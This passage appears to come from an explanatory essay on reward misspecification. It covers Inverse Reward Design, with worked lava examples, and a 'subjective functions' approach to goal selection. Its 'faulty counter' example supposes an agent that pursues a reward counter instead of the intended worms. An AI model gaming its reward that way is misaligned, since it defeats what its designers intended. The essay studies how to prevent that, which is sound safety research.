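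In their main example, the designer plans for grass, dirt and a target, and forgets that there may be lava. Since the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on $w^\top\tilde\phi$ or $\tilde Z(w)$, and the agent's belief about lava stays at its prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and 1, the target is worth 1, and each step costs 0.1. A four-step route crosses one lava cell and a seven-step route avoids it. On average the short route is worth 0.6 and the long one 0.3, so an agent that maximises the average takes the short route. In the worst case the short route is worth −0.4 and the long one is still worth 0.3, so an agent that plans for the worst case takes the long route. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects the designer only if the agent is also cautious.

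Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious agents of this kind on grid maps in which lava covered 5% of the test environment and none of the training environment. The agents entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. They also did so in a harder version, where they received 50 raw numbers for each cell and no lava indicator. The method did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

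The same reasoning would help with the faulty counter. Suppose the agent considers two possible goals, raising the counter and eating worms, which give the same rewards everywhere the designer tested. The plate is worth 10 under one goal and 0 under the other, while the worm is worth 1 under both, so a cautious agent goes left to the worm. But someone has to include eating worms among the possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior covers something close to the true reward. Their cautious agent would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea but still assumes that the designer's reward works approximately as intended in the training environment.

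### Letting the agent choose its own goals

*Subjective functions* drops the outside objective altogether. The expected prediction error that its agent uses to pick goals simplifies, for a goal $g$, to

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the return the agent can get by pursuing the goal, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its current estimate of that return. If the agent can get 1 from reaching the end of a maze but expects 0.2, the goal scores 0.8. Once it has learned the route and expects 1, the goal scores 0 and the agent moves on. Impossible goals score 0 or less, so the agent favours goals it can learn to reach but hasn't yet.

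The paper judges such functions by whether they lead the agent to cover many goals, expand that coverage efficiently, reuse computations the agent already makes, resist self-deception, and still work when the environment is described differently. None of these criteria refers to what a designer wants the agent to do. That suits a designer who wants an agent to keep acquiring skills, but an agent built this way to eat worms would lose interest once it was good at finding them. The paper proposes adding ordinary value to the score, which would keep the agent interested in rewards it has already learned to get, but someone would have to set the weight on that term. No experiment yet shows which goals such an agent would choose.
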